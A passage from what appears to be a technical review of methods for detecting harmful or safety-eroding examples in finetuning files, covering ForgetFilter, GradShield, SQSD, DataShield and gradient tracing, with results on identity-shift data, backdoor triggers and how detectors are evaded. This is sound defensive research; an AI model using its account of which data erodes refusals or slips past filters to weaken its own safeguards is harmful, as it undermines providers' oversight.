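In those tests, the safe examples covered the same kind of problem as the unsafe ones. A provider doesn't know in advance what a customer's file contains, so it will sometimes choose safe examples that cover a different problem. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* tests this case in a control experiment that pairs toxic data with safe examples about bias.

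The model's average forgetting of toxic text was about 60% with matching safe examples and about 19% with the bias examples. The model forgot unrelated data slightly more, at about 20.6%, and nontoxic text much less, at 7.3%.

With a threshold of 0.1, the average toxic example would still be over the line, but so would the average unrelated one. These averages don't tell us exactly how many examples the filter would flag, but they do set a minimum. Forgetting can't exceed 1, so if a share $s$ of the examples is above the threshold, the average is at most

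$$s \cdot 1 + (1-s)\cdot 0.1$$

An average of 0.206 therefore requires $s$ to be at least 12%, and an average of 0.19 requires at least 10%. The true shares are probably much higher, because they would equal these minimums only if the model had completely forgotten every flagged example and all the others sat exactly at the threshold.

This could make the filter useless on a customer's file. If a file has 950 ordinary task examples and 50 toxic ones, and half of each group exceeds the threshold, the filter flags 475 ordinary examples and 25 toxic ones. Its precision is then 5%, no better than picking examples at random. Raising the threshold is unlikely to help, because the unrelated examples have the higher average.

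The model still forgot toxic text more than nontoxic text, so the score might help identify toxic text in a file with only one kind of writing, such as chat logs. It can't reliably separate toxic chat from database queries.

The control also helps explain why the method works when it does. Safe examples about toxicity contradict the toxic examples, because they teach the model to answer politely where the toxic ones taught it to be abusive. Examples about bias mostly don't contradict the toxic ones, and after training on them the model forgets the toxic text about as much as any other text it has stopped training on. If aligned models had a general tendency to forget unsafe text, the model should have forgotten the toxic text more than other text here too. The result agrees with Maini and colleagues' theorem, in which whether the model forgets an example depends on whether the second dataset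 contradicts it.

A provider would therefore need safe examples for every kind of harm it wants to detect. If a customer's file contains a kind of harm the provider hasn't anticipated, ForgetFilter may rank the harmful examples no higher than the customer's ordinary data.

### Which safety examples the model forgets

If contradiction drives forgetting, reversing the experiment by continuing training on toxic text should make the model forget its polite answers and keep the toxic ones. If aligned models instead retain unsafe text less well, the polite answers should mostly survive.

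A finetuning job is already a reversed experiment of this kind whenever the customer's file contains harmful data. The developer's safety training is the first round, and the customer's file is the second. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, measured which safety examples models forget during such jobs. Each safety example pairs a potentially malicious prompt with a safe response. At each of $T$ checks during finetuning, they set $\text{HS}_i^t$ to 1 if the model gave a harmful answer to prompt $i$ and to 0 otherwise, and they counted

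$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\left(\text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. If the model answered a prompt safely before finetuning and harmfully at 3 of 10 checks, the count is 3. Any count above zero means the model forgot the example at some point.

Chen and colleagues finetuned a model on film reviews, with harmful examples making up 0%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 10% or 20%, the model forgot about twice as many safety examples as with none. Harmful data therefore makes models forget safe answers, as the contradiction account predicts. But the model also forgot safety examples when the data contained nothing harmful, so contradiction can't be the only cause. Some of the forgetting seems to come from changing the model's weights for any reason, like the forgetting of unrelated data in the mismatched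 control.

A provider could use this as a monitor by testing the model on its own set of safety prompts throughout each job. Unlike with ForgetFilter, the provider wouldn't have to guess what kind of harm the file contains or choose safe examples that contradict it. The monitor might even respond to safety-eroding examples, whose text looks harmless, because it measures their effect on the model.

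The set of prompts could be small. The model forgot much the same safety examples at all three shares of harmful data, and the forgotten examples also overlapped substantially between jobs on film reviews, math problems and news topics. The vulnerable examples were often of kinds that were scarce in the safety training data, and the model's loss on them was more sensitive to small changes in its weights. Chen and colleagues identify them in advance by finetuning on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, with 10% harmful data added. However, if the same prompts fail whatever the file contains, the provider can learn little about what is wrong with the file from the pattern of failures.

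Harmless files would also set off this monitor. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) fully finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. The effect also depended on the model in *DataShield* (2026), where finetuning on Alpaca severely weakened Qwen2.5's safety but had no obvious effect on Llama 3's. A provider would need to know how many safety prompts each model normally fails after a harmless job of the same size and type before it could treat a higher number as suspicious.

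A correct alarm shows that the customized model has become less safe, which may be reason enough not to deploy it, but it doesn't identify which examples in the file are responsible. The provider could narrow the search by testing the model on the safety prompts after every training step. With 20 examples in a batch, each sudden failure could still be due to any of those 20, or to examples in earlier batches if the optimizer carried over part of their effect.

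### How fast models learn unsafe text

The first round of training might make the second unnecessary if models learned unsafe examples at a distinctive speed. The evidence so far suggests that models learn unsafe examples quickly, but not at a speed that distinguishes them from ordinary data.

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 2 7B for 20 epochs on 800 grade-school math problems and 200 harmful examples. Ordinary finetuning lowered the loss on both groups. Under standard safety training, the harmful examples started with large gradients, so any initial difference in loss can soon shrink.

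A small number of harmful examples is enough to change the model's behavior. When all 1,000 examples were harmless, the finetuned model gave harmful answers to 2.05% of the test prompts. That rose to 10.68% with 50 harmful examples and 27.85% with 250.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) finetuned four models on harmful data, with and without defenses meant to make harmful behavior harder to learn, and measured each model at 21 points during training. In most of the 72 runs with a defended model, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training data as in the undefended model. After three epochs at one learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

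These scores measure answers to test requests, not the loss on individual training examples, so they are indirect evidence about per-example curves. They still suggest that a provider would miss most of the change by measuring only at the end of each epoch. Providers also can't rely on defenses of this kind to slow the learning of harmful examples enough to make them stand out.

The more useful first-round signal may be where an example starts. Nguyen and colleagues compare the probability of the recorded answer $y$ with that of a standard refusal $y_r$ to the same prompt $x$:

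$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. An aligned model should be more likely to refuse a harmful request than to answer it, so harmful examples should score low. Before finetuning, they generally scored lower than the math problems. Antibody uses the score to give suspicious examples less weight in each batch, and recalculates it during training. On models that had already received special safety training, adding these weights cut the rate of harmful answers from 13.02% to 4.44%, although math accuracy fell from about 16% to about 14%.

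This score would need a correction for length before it could filter mixed customer files, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. For example, a harmless answer of 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 has a log-probability of −200. If the refusal's log-probability is −30, the score is −170. A harmful answer of 40 tokens with an average loss of 1.5 has a log-probability of −60, and with a refusal at −5 its score is −55. The harmless example looks far more suspicious because its score is lower. The math problems and harmful answers in the experiment may have been similar enough in length to avoid this problem, but a real file could easily contain both one-line replies and long reports.

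### Forgotten behavior can return

When ForgetFilter's second round makes a model stop giving an unsafe answer, the model may still be able to give it. Zhao and colleagues also alternated between training on unsafe and safe data. The safe rounds suppressed the unsafe behavior, but it returned when training on unsafe data resumed. That alone doesn't prove that the model retained anything through the safe rounds, because it could have learned the same text from scratch each time. If the model relearned the text faster than it first learned it, that would suggest it had retained something.

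*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* tested relearning on its artificial grammar. If a network was trained on the full grammar again after it had stopped using the deleted rules, but before its internal representations of them deteriorated, it relearned three of the four levels of rules faster than an untrained network learned them. After very long finetuning, most of this advantage was gone.

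The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{output}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Finetuning changes a model's outputs and damages its representations over different numbers of steps. The outputs change because the gradients keep pointing in the same direction, while the representations deteriorate because random differences between batches slowly move the weights away from their original values. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth means the outputs take 10 times as many steps to change and the representations take 100 times as many to deteriorate. Finetuning normally uses low learning rates, so a short second round will probably end after the behavior has disappeared but while the knowledge behind it remains.

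A small model trained on English and French showed the same pattern. During finetuning on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100. Its French recovered almost immediately when the researchers resumed bilingual training at step 100, but took much longer to recover when they resumed it at step 1,000 or later. The researchers also finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder to use particular code formatting, but found a similar pattern only in some cases, so the effect may be weaker or harder to measure in larger pretrained models.

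Other work finds that safety training in particular tends to hide information without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared models trained to avoid certain questions with models trained to unlearn the answers. The models trained to avoid questions stopped giving the target information sooner, but they recovered nearly all of it within a few steps of training on text with similar sentence structure, while the models trained to unlearn recovered less.

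Ordinary finetuning can undo the effects of unlearning. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), one unlearning method lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge to 37.4%, but ordinary finetuning raised it to 82.0%. The original model scored 84.5% after the same finetuning.

Refusals can be restored just as easily. After 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues restored them completely with 10 safety examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without any further training, starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut one version of Llama 3.1's compliance with harmful requests from 85.7% to 34.85%. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the finetuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, so the earlier layers had evidently kept most of the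 information needed to recognize a harmful request.

This suggests a second reason why ForgetFilter might work. The safe examples could reactivate refusals that the model has kept since its original safety training, so they may not have to contradict each harmful answer. If so, a short round of training on a few general refusals might make the model abandon many kinds of harmful answer, and the provider wouldn't need matching examples for each kind.

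The control with toxic text and bias examples counts against this idea, since safe examples on one subject did little to remove unsafe answers on another. But toxic text is often a matter of tone, so a model may handle it differently from a dangerous request it has learned to refuse. Running the same control on a current model, with dangerous requests and general refusals, would show whether a mismatch in subject is still a problem. Reactivated refusals could also cause false alarms. If a security company's file contained legitimate answers about malware, the model might start refusing those prompts too, and ForgetFilter would flag the examples.

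*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes safety finetuning as often acting like a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. Such suppression is a reason to remove harmful examples before training instead of trying to correct their effects afterward. By contrast, the paper reports that 6.9-billion-parameter language models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious finetuning on text about biological threats when their developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A finetuning provider can't change what its base model learned in pretraining, but it can keep a customer's harmful examples from adding to it.

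## Scoring examples by the direction in which they move the model

Safety-eroding examples are hard to filter out. Their text is harmless, so moderation tools usually pass them, and a model may learn them as easily as any other ordinary answer. Much recent work therefore estimates whether a training step on an example would make the model less safe, rather than how fast the model learns it. Gradient alignment can be used for this if the provider measures it against a fixed set of unsafe examples instead of the rest of the customer's file.

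### Harmless data can move a model toward an unsafe one

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's weights move during ordinary finetuning. To get a "danger direction" $V_{\text{danger}}$, they finetuned an aligned model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted its original weights from the new ones. They made one such direction from each of two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. For a "safety direction" $V_{\text{safety}}$, they trained the same model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Moving the weights along either danger direction made all three of their models less safe. Moving them along the safety direction made two of the models safer, but did not consistently improve the safety of Llama 2, which was already very safe.

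They then finetuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_t$ the model after $t$ steps, the distance it has moved along a direction $V$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{(\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot V}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

This distance grew steadily for both danger directions and stayed near zero for the safety direction. The model's safety score, assigned by a separate rating model, fell much less evenly. It fell only from 5.0 to 4.0 while the distance grew from 0 to about 6, then dropped below 1.0 as the distance grew more slowly. A provider that tested the model partway through such a job could easily conclude that the data was harmless.

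The drift appeared in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. It also grew with the amount of data. As the number of Alpaca examples rose from 3,000 to 50,000, the final distance along the BeaverTails direction rose from about 8 to 12, and the safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

Some of this drift may come from supervised finetuning in general rather than from danger, since any two rounds of it might move the weights in partly the same way. The danger directions came from supervised finetuning on written answers, and the models were finetuned on Dolly and Alpaca in the same way, while the safety direction came from a different kind of training. A third direction, built like the danger directions but from harmless answers, would show how much of the drift comes from supervised finetuning in general.

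### SQSD: comparing each example's update with two directions

If the drift causes the damage, the examples that add most to it should be the riskiest. Wang and colleagues' method, SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation), scores each example $z$ in three steps:

1. Compute the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step on the example would make to each weight matrix $m$ that has a LoRA adapter.
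2. Scale each change to length 1, and take its inner product with the danger direction and with the safety direction for that matrix, both also scaled to length 1.
3. Subtract the second inner product from the first, and add up the results over all the matrices.

$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert}\cdot\left(\hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right)$$

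A high score means that the example pushes the model more toward the unsafe version than toward the safe one.

The scaling matters because short answers have large gradients. In Dolly, the 1,000 shortest answers had losses between 2 and 12, while answers of 40 to 49 tokens mostly had losses between 1 and 4. The first token of an answer and an unusually early stop are both hard to predict, and a short answer has few other tokens to bring the average loss down. Without the scaling, the answers in SQSD's top-ranked group averaged only 12 tokens, and training on them did little damage. A filter that flagged high losses would also tend to flag short answers.

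SQSD also has a link to the loss. For a small step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ on example $z$,

$$(\theta' - \theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{danger}} - \theta) \approx \eta\,\big[L(z,\theta) - L(z,\theta_{\text{danger}})\big]$$

The projection is positive when the unsafe model predicts the recorded answer better than the starting model. Before scaling, SQSD roughly measures how much better an unsafe model predicts the answer than a safe model. The approximation is loose because $\theta_{\text{danger}}$ is a training run away from $\theta$. The score compares the losses of two models at one moment, whereas a per-example curve follows one model's loss over time.

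### How well SQSD ranks harmless data

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in each dataset by risk, formed five groups of 1,000 across the ranking, and finetuned a separate model on each group. In one test, they used the BeaverTails direction to rank Dolly, an ordinary dataset. The Qwen3 models finetuned on its five groups gave harmful answers to 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of harmful test questions, from the riskiest group to the safest.

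The table compares SQSD with several other rankings, averaging the published results over three models and two datasets. The reward model rates the safety of the text. LARF, from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), compares the model's internal activations on an example with its activations on safe and unsafe examples. Bi-Anchoring compares the example's gradient with the gradients of safe and unsafe examples. Self-Inf-N uses the size of the example's gradient and the length of its answer. The gap is the harmful-answer rate for the riskiest group minus the rate for the safest.

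| Ranking | Average gap, in percentage points | Settings where the rate fell from each group to the next |
|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | 55.3 | 5 of 6 |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | 44.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Bi-Anchoring, gradients | 6.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Self-Inf-N | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |

SQSD was clearly best at ordering the middle groups, but at the extremes the reward model, which uses only the text, did about as well as SQSD with the Aegis direction. Some safety-eroding examples may therefore be easier to recognize from their text than their name suggests, at least for a tool that ranks examples instead of applying a fixed cutoff for harm.

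The choice of starting point raises a more serious doubt. SQSD gave good rankings only when Wang and colleagues computed the updates from a model whose safety was changing quickly. For the danger direction, they used checkpoints from an earlier finetuning run on ordinary data. With Qwen3, this was step 5,850 of about 6,250, after most of the damage had happened. They usually took the most sensitive checkpoint, but in three of twelve cases they took the third or fourth because the first gave scores that did not predict the damage consistently. A provider scoring a new file wouldn't know which checkpoint worked until it had trained and tested models on the ranked groups, so its results would probably be somewhat worse than the published ones.

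The scores transferred between models. Scores from Qwen3 8B correctly ranked the five Dolly groups by risk for Qwen3 32B, whose harmful-answer rate fell from 28.9% after finetuning on the riskiest group to 2.0% after finetuning on the safest. Scores from Llama 3.1 also ranked Alpaca correctly for Qwen3. A provider could therefore score a file on a small model before finetuning a larger one, which would save a lot of computation.

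### GradShield: estimating what removing an example would do

SQSD's danger direction stands in for unsafe behavior. GradShield, from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, starts from the behavior itself. Its ideal score for an example $x$ is the expected safety $S$ of a model finetuned without it, minus the expected safety of a model finetuned with it:

$$\text{score}^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta_{\text{without } x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta_{\text{with } x})\big]$$

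Computing this directly would take a separate finetuning job for every example. Hu and colleagues prove that for a small learning rate $\eta$ it is approximately

$$\text{score}^*(x) \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u(x,\theta)\cdot \nabla S(\theta)\big]$$

Here $u(x,\theta)$ is the example's gradient after the optimizer has processed it, and $\nabla S$ is the direction in which safety rises fastest. Training moves the weights by $-\eta u$, so a positive inner product means the step makes the model less safe. The error in the approximation grows with the number of training steps.

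GradShield reduces the computation needed for the score in two ways. It computes the score only at the original model, not at every point in training, and it measures safety with a single harmful prompt. On that prompt, $S$ is the model's raw score for starting its answer with "I" minus its raw score for starting with "Sure", since refusals tend to begin with "I" and harmful answers with "Sure". One prompt seems to be enough, because scores from a single prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others.

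The provider doesn't have to choose a cutoff in advance:

1. Finetune the model on the whole file and test its safety. If it passes, release it.
2. If it fails, score every example. Fit one bell curve to the scores, then fit a mixture of two.
3. If the mixture fits much better, put the cutoff at the top of the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, put it two standard deviations above the average score.
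4. Remove the examples above the cutoff, finetune the original model on the rest, and test both its safety and its performance on the customer's task.
5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the cutoff and try again. If it has become too poor at the task, raise the cutoff. If no cutoff works within a set number of rounds, reject the job.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples of one of three kinds. The first kind directly answers dangerous questions. The second comes from dialogues in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The third, identity-shift data, gives the assistant a new, obedient identity without any openly harmful content. The table gives the share of 100 harmful test requests that the finetuned model did not refuse. The GradShield results use one round of filtering.

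| Defense | Dangerous answers | Red-team dialogues | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Adding 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The identity-shift column is the most important. Llama Guard did well when the harm was in the text and badly when it wasn't, while GradShield did well in both cases. On four other tasks with dangerous answers mixed in, GradShield kept the rate at 5% or less, versus at least 96% without a defense. An attacker also can't easily get around GradShield's choice of first word by changing how the harmful answers begin. When every harmful answer began "I can help with this", the rate after filtering was 7%.

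One round of filtering was enough for files with up to 30% harmful data. At 50%, the rate was 26% after the first round and 1% after the second. At 90%, it was still 25% after two rounds.

Because these figures describe the finished models, they don't show how many harmless examples GradShield discarded. But performance on the customer's tasks hardly dropped, so GradShield can't have removed much data that those tasks needed.

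Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, or 25% of a four-epoch job. A file that fails the first safety test needs four epochs for the first model, about one for the scores and up to four for the second model, so filtering can make the job more than twice as long. For a file that passes, the only extra step is the safety test, which a careful provider would run anyway.

GradShield therefore never examines a file if the model trained on it passes the test. Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors and attacks that hide harmful requests in a cipher, because the finetuned model can pass an ordinary safety test in both cases. The score would probably also miss examples that teach insecure code or a political bias, since these may not change how the model begins its answer to a dangerous request.

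### Measuring compliance inside the model

*DataShield* and LARF use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, instead of gradients. *DataShield* found that after ordinary finetuning, Llama 3 could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but was more likely to comply with any request. The method therefore scores how strongly each example encourages compliance.

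To do this, it takes 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracts the average activation on the refusals from the average on the harmful answers. This gives a compliance direction $v$. An example's score is

$$(h_{\text{answer}} - h_{\text{prompt}})\cdot v$$

where $h_{\text{answer}}$ is the average activation over the recorded answer and $h_{\text{prompt}}$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which stands in for the answer the original model would have given.

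*DataShield* also tested removing the worst examples and training on the rest, as a provider would. It removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples. With Llama 3.1 and Alpaca, this cut the harmful-answer rate on one benchmark from 61.75% to 32.50%, compared with 11.00% for the original model. With Llama 3 and Dolly, the rate fell only from 79.00% to 60.00%, compared with 12.75% for the original model. In the second case, training on the 8,000 lowest-scoring examples therefore still produced most of the increase in harmful answers. This is consistent with much of the dataset contributing to the drift, and it means that a filter can rank examples correctly and still leave the provider with an unsafe model.

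LARF finds the layer that most affects refusals by scaling each layer's weights slightly up and then slightly down and measuring how the number of refusals changes. At that layer, it scores each example by its similarity to the average unsafe answer minus its similarity to the average refusal. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its harmful-answer rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39.0%, compared with 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples. Ranking the dataset took about half an hour.

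LARF helped less with specialized data, which is closer to what many customers upload. For Llama 3 trained on code, filtering with LARF gave a harmful-answer rate of 22.00%, compared with 28.00% for the random baseline. The differences were smaller for medical questions (28.75% versus 29.25%) and math (18.00% versus 18.75%). How well LARF works also depends on the model. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3, it separated the extremes of Dolly better than SQSD did, with a gap of 83 points, but for Llama 2 the gap was slightly below zero.

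### Tracing a bad answer back to its examples

A provider that already has some examples of the harm can search a finetuning set for others that move the model in a similar direction. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with DABUF, which ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of known unsafe examples. In one test, the data contained 97 unsafe conversations among more than 41,000 others, or about 0.23%. This is closer to the share a provider might face than the roughly 9% in Hu and colleagues' main tests.

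DABUF first used the finished model's harmful answers as the examples to match. This worked poorly for long answers because the many ordinary tokens outweighed the few harmful ones, as they do in an average loss. Results were better when Llama Guard picked out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, people checked them by hand, and DABUF searched for others like them. DABUF improved on existing detectors by up to 7.5% in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a ranking puts harmful examples first. However, the second version needs a text classifier to find the first unsafe examples, so it can miss a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognize at all.

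Representation gradient tracing, from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), gave far better rankings. For each training example, it joins two vectors into one. The first is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which shows how that activation would have to change to produce the answer. The method builds the same combined vector for a bad answer from the finetuned model, then ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to it.

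In one test, the finetuning file contained 250 harmful examples and 4,750 ordinary ones. On three models, between 96.6% and 99.2% of the 250 top-ranked examples were harmful. Because the file had exactly 250 harmful examples, these figures are also the recall. The area under the precision-recall curve was at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The best other method, which compares gradients of the model's weights, scored between 0.59 and 0.73.

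It did equally well on a backdoor whose trigger was the prefix "TY". At least 99.7% of the top 250 examples were poisoned, while the other methods ranked poisoned examples little better than chance. But each search started from a prompt that already contained the trigger, and a provider that hasn't found the trigger wouldn't have such a prompt. The poisoned examples also all began with the same prefix, so they were probably easy to match to that prompt.

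The method is better suited to finding overtly harmful data, because the provider's own safety test supplies the bad answers. If a customized model fails the test, the provider can trace each harmful answer back to examples in the file and read the ones ranked highest. The method was tested on harmful answers, backdoors and false facts, so it is less clear what it would find if thousands of harmless examples had each weakened the model a little.

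### Gradients depend on how the provider aligned the model

The gradient of a harmful example isn't a fixed property of its text. Antibody changes the developer's safety training so that harmful examples have small gradients later. Nguyen and colleagues add a penalty for sharpness, which measures how much a small change in the weights could lower the loss on harmful data:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi) \approx \rho\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \rVert$$

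The minimum is over all models $\phi$ within a distance $\rho$ of the current one. The approximation on the right holds for small $\rho$, so reducing the sharpness also reduces the gradient. The ordinary part of the safety training keeps the harmful loss high. According to Nguyen and colleagues, harmful examples then have a high loss but a negligible gradient at the start of finetuning, whereas their gradients start large after standard safety training.

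This change alone cut harmful answers after finetuning from 23.94% to 13.02%, but it could also interfere with detection. GradShield's score grows with the size of an example's update, so a cutoff that suits one version of a base model may be wrong for the next. SQSD removes the effect of size by scaling, but the direction of a very small update may be mostly noise. Loss curves would also change, because a model improves slowly on an example with a small gradient. A model could therefore learn the same harmful text quickly after one kind of safety training and slowly after another.

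The scores can also fail when the model computing them has lost some of its original alignment. Hu and colleagues computed GradShield's scores with models that had already trained on a mix of harmless and harmful data. The scores no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and models finetuned on the filtered data became highly harmful. A provider that lets customers finetune an already customized model should therefore compute the scores with its original aligned model.

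### Direction scores compared with loss curves

When examples in a file conflict, a direction score can show which ones are harmful, because the provider defines unsafe behavior through a set of bad answers, a safety test or a harmful prompt. A loss curve needs no such definition, but it can't identify the harmful examples because it only shows how each example relates to the rest of the file. The direction score covers only the kinds of harm included in the provider's definition. ForgetFilter has the same weakness, since it depends on safe examples that match the harm.

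How much the choice of reference data matters depends on the harm. Many kinds of bad data weaken refusals, and one definition of harm seems to cover many of them. GradShield caught identity-shift examples even though its only prompt was an ordinary harmful request. But changing the reference set changed SQSD's average gap by 11 points, although both sets consisted of openly unsafe answers. For harms that leave refusals intact, the provider needs separate references. Pan and colleagues, for instance, traced gender bias from biased outputs.

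Direction scores also suit short finetuning jobs better than learning or forgetting times do. A provider can compute most direction scores before training, with one pass over the file, but must take repeated measurements to get a learning time and run a second round of training to get a forgetting time.

None of these studies runs a detector based on learning time, forgetting or a full loss curve on the same data as a direction score. A comparison between Self-Inf-N and SQSD comes close. Self-Inf-N relies largely on the squared size of an example's gradient, which approximates how fast a step on that example lowers its own loss. Its average gap is 6.5 points, against 55.3 or 44.5 for SQSD, which suggests that the initial speed of learning does little to identify which harmless examples erode safety. The comparison doesn't test a full loss curve, which also reflects training on the other examples.

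The other comparison involves SEAL, which trains a ranker using losses on both safe data and the customer's data. When *DataShield* removed the 20% of examples that each method ranked highest, SEAL left safer models than the two gradient-based filters on one benchmark in all six settings, but less safe ones than LARF or DataShield. These results need some caution because, in a separate test, *DataShield* lists identical harmful-answer rates for SEAL's riskiest and safest 1,000 examples in 16 of 18 cases, which is probably a reporting error. In Hu and colleagues' test with dangerous answers, SEAL left the rate unchanged at 98%.

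Researchers could fairly easily test learning time and second-round forgetting directly, because Wang and colleagues' five-group design works with any score. They would rank the same Dolly examples by either measure, split them into five groups, finetune a model on each group, and check whether the harmful-answer rate falls from the first group to the last.

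## False alarms on rare but legitimate data

A detector that flags only 2% of harmless examples can still flag a large share of the unusual ones. A rare legitimate example, like the double-charge ticket, can have almost the same first-round curve as a mislabeled one. A provider that removes late-learned examples will therefore remove many rare ones too, perhaps including the customer's only examples of some kinds of case.

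### Which customers have unusual data

An example can look unusual because few others in the file are like it, or because the model saw little text like it before finetuning. One Welsh support ticket among thousands in English is unusual for the first reason. In a file written entirely in Welsh, training on each ticket helps the model predict the others, but their losses may all start high because the model predicts Welsh less well than English. A provider that used the same loss cutoff for every customer might flag most of that file.

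Safety training can make legitimate text look unusual too. A security company's malware reports explain how attacks work, a drug charity's advice covers doses and overdoses, and a law firm's evidence may include threats. An aligned model may start with a high loss on such text because it resembles what its developer trained it not to produce. Scores that measure compliance, such as DataShield's, could also raise false alarms, since a helpful answer about malware complies with a request that sounds dangerous.

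A content moderation company's finetuning file usually has the abusive post in the prompt and a label such as "harassment" as the answer. The loss usually leaves out the prompt, so the post doesn't raise the loss curve directly. Monitoring the curve might therefore cause fewer false alarms on this data than the text screening that blocked Ayala's job. Removing abusive text can also defeat the customer's purpose. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) cites earlier evidence that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data makes models worse at classifying toxicity.

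### Why a model has to memorize rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why losing rare examples can make a model less accurate. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example, a few common and most rare. Photos of birds, for instance, cover many species, angles and backgrounds. A model often can't make good predictions on a kind until it has seen at least one example of it, and many kinds appear exactly once in the dataset.

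Some of these kinds make up around $1/n$ of all data, so they will probably appear again, and memorizing the one example improves the model's accuracy. Others are so rare that memorizing them gains almost nothing. An algorithm can't distinguish the two from a single example, so it has to memorize both to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman proves that a model's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus

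$$\tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off examples the model fails to fit}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind. The ratio $\tau_1$ is the average share of future data that belongs to a kind, given that the kind appeared exactly once in training. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Each one-off example the model fails to fit lowers its accuracy by about $0.47/n$. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a model that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points.

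The same argument applies to wrong labels. If a mislabeled example belongs to a common kind, similar examples show the correct label, and the model doesn't need to memorize the wrong one. But if it is the only example of its kind, the training set has no similar examples to show that the label is wrong. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, similarly describes mislabeled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable at training time.

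This abstract model may overstate how much a finetuning customer would lose, because a pretrained language model has already learned something about many kinds of text that are rare in the customer's file. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorization can hurt performance when the data contains many errors.

### How much removal costs

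Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photos. They defined the memorization of example $i$ as the difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{mem}_i = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" estimated memorization by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. In ImageNet, a large photo collection, about 32% of the training photos had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is small, probably because the memorized photos included mislabeled photos and useless outliers as well as useful rare examples.

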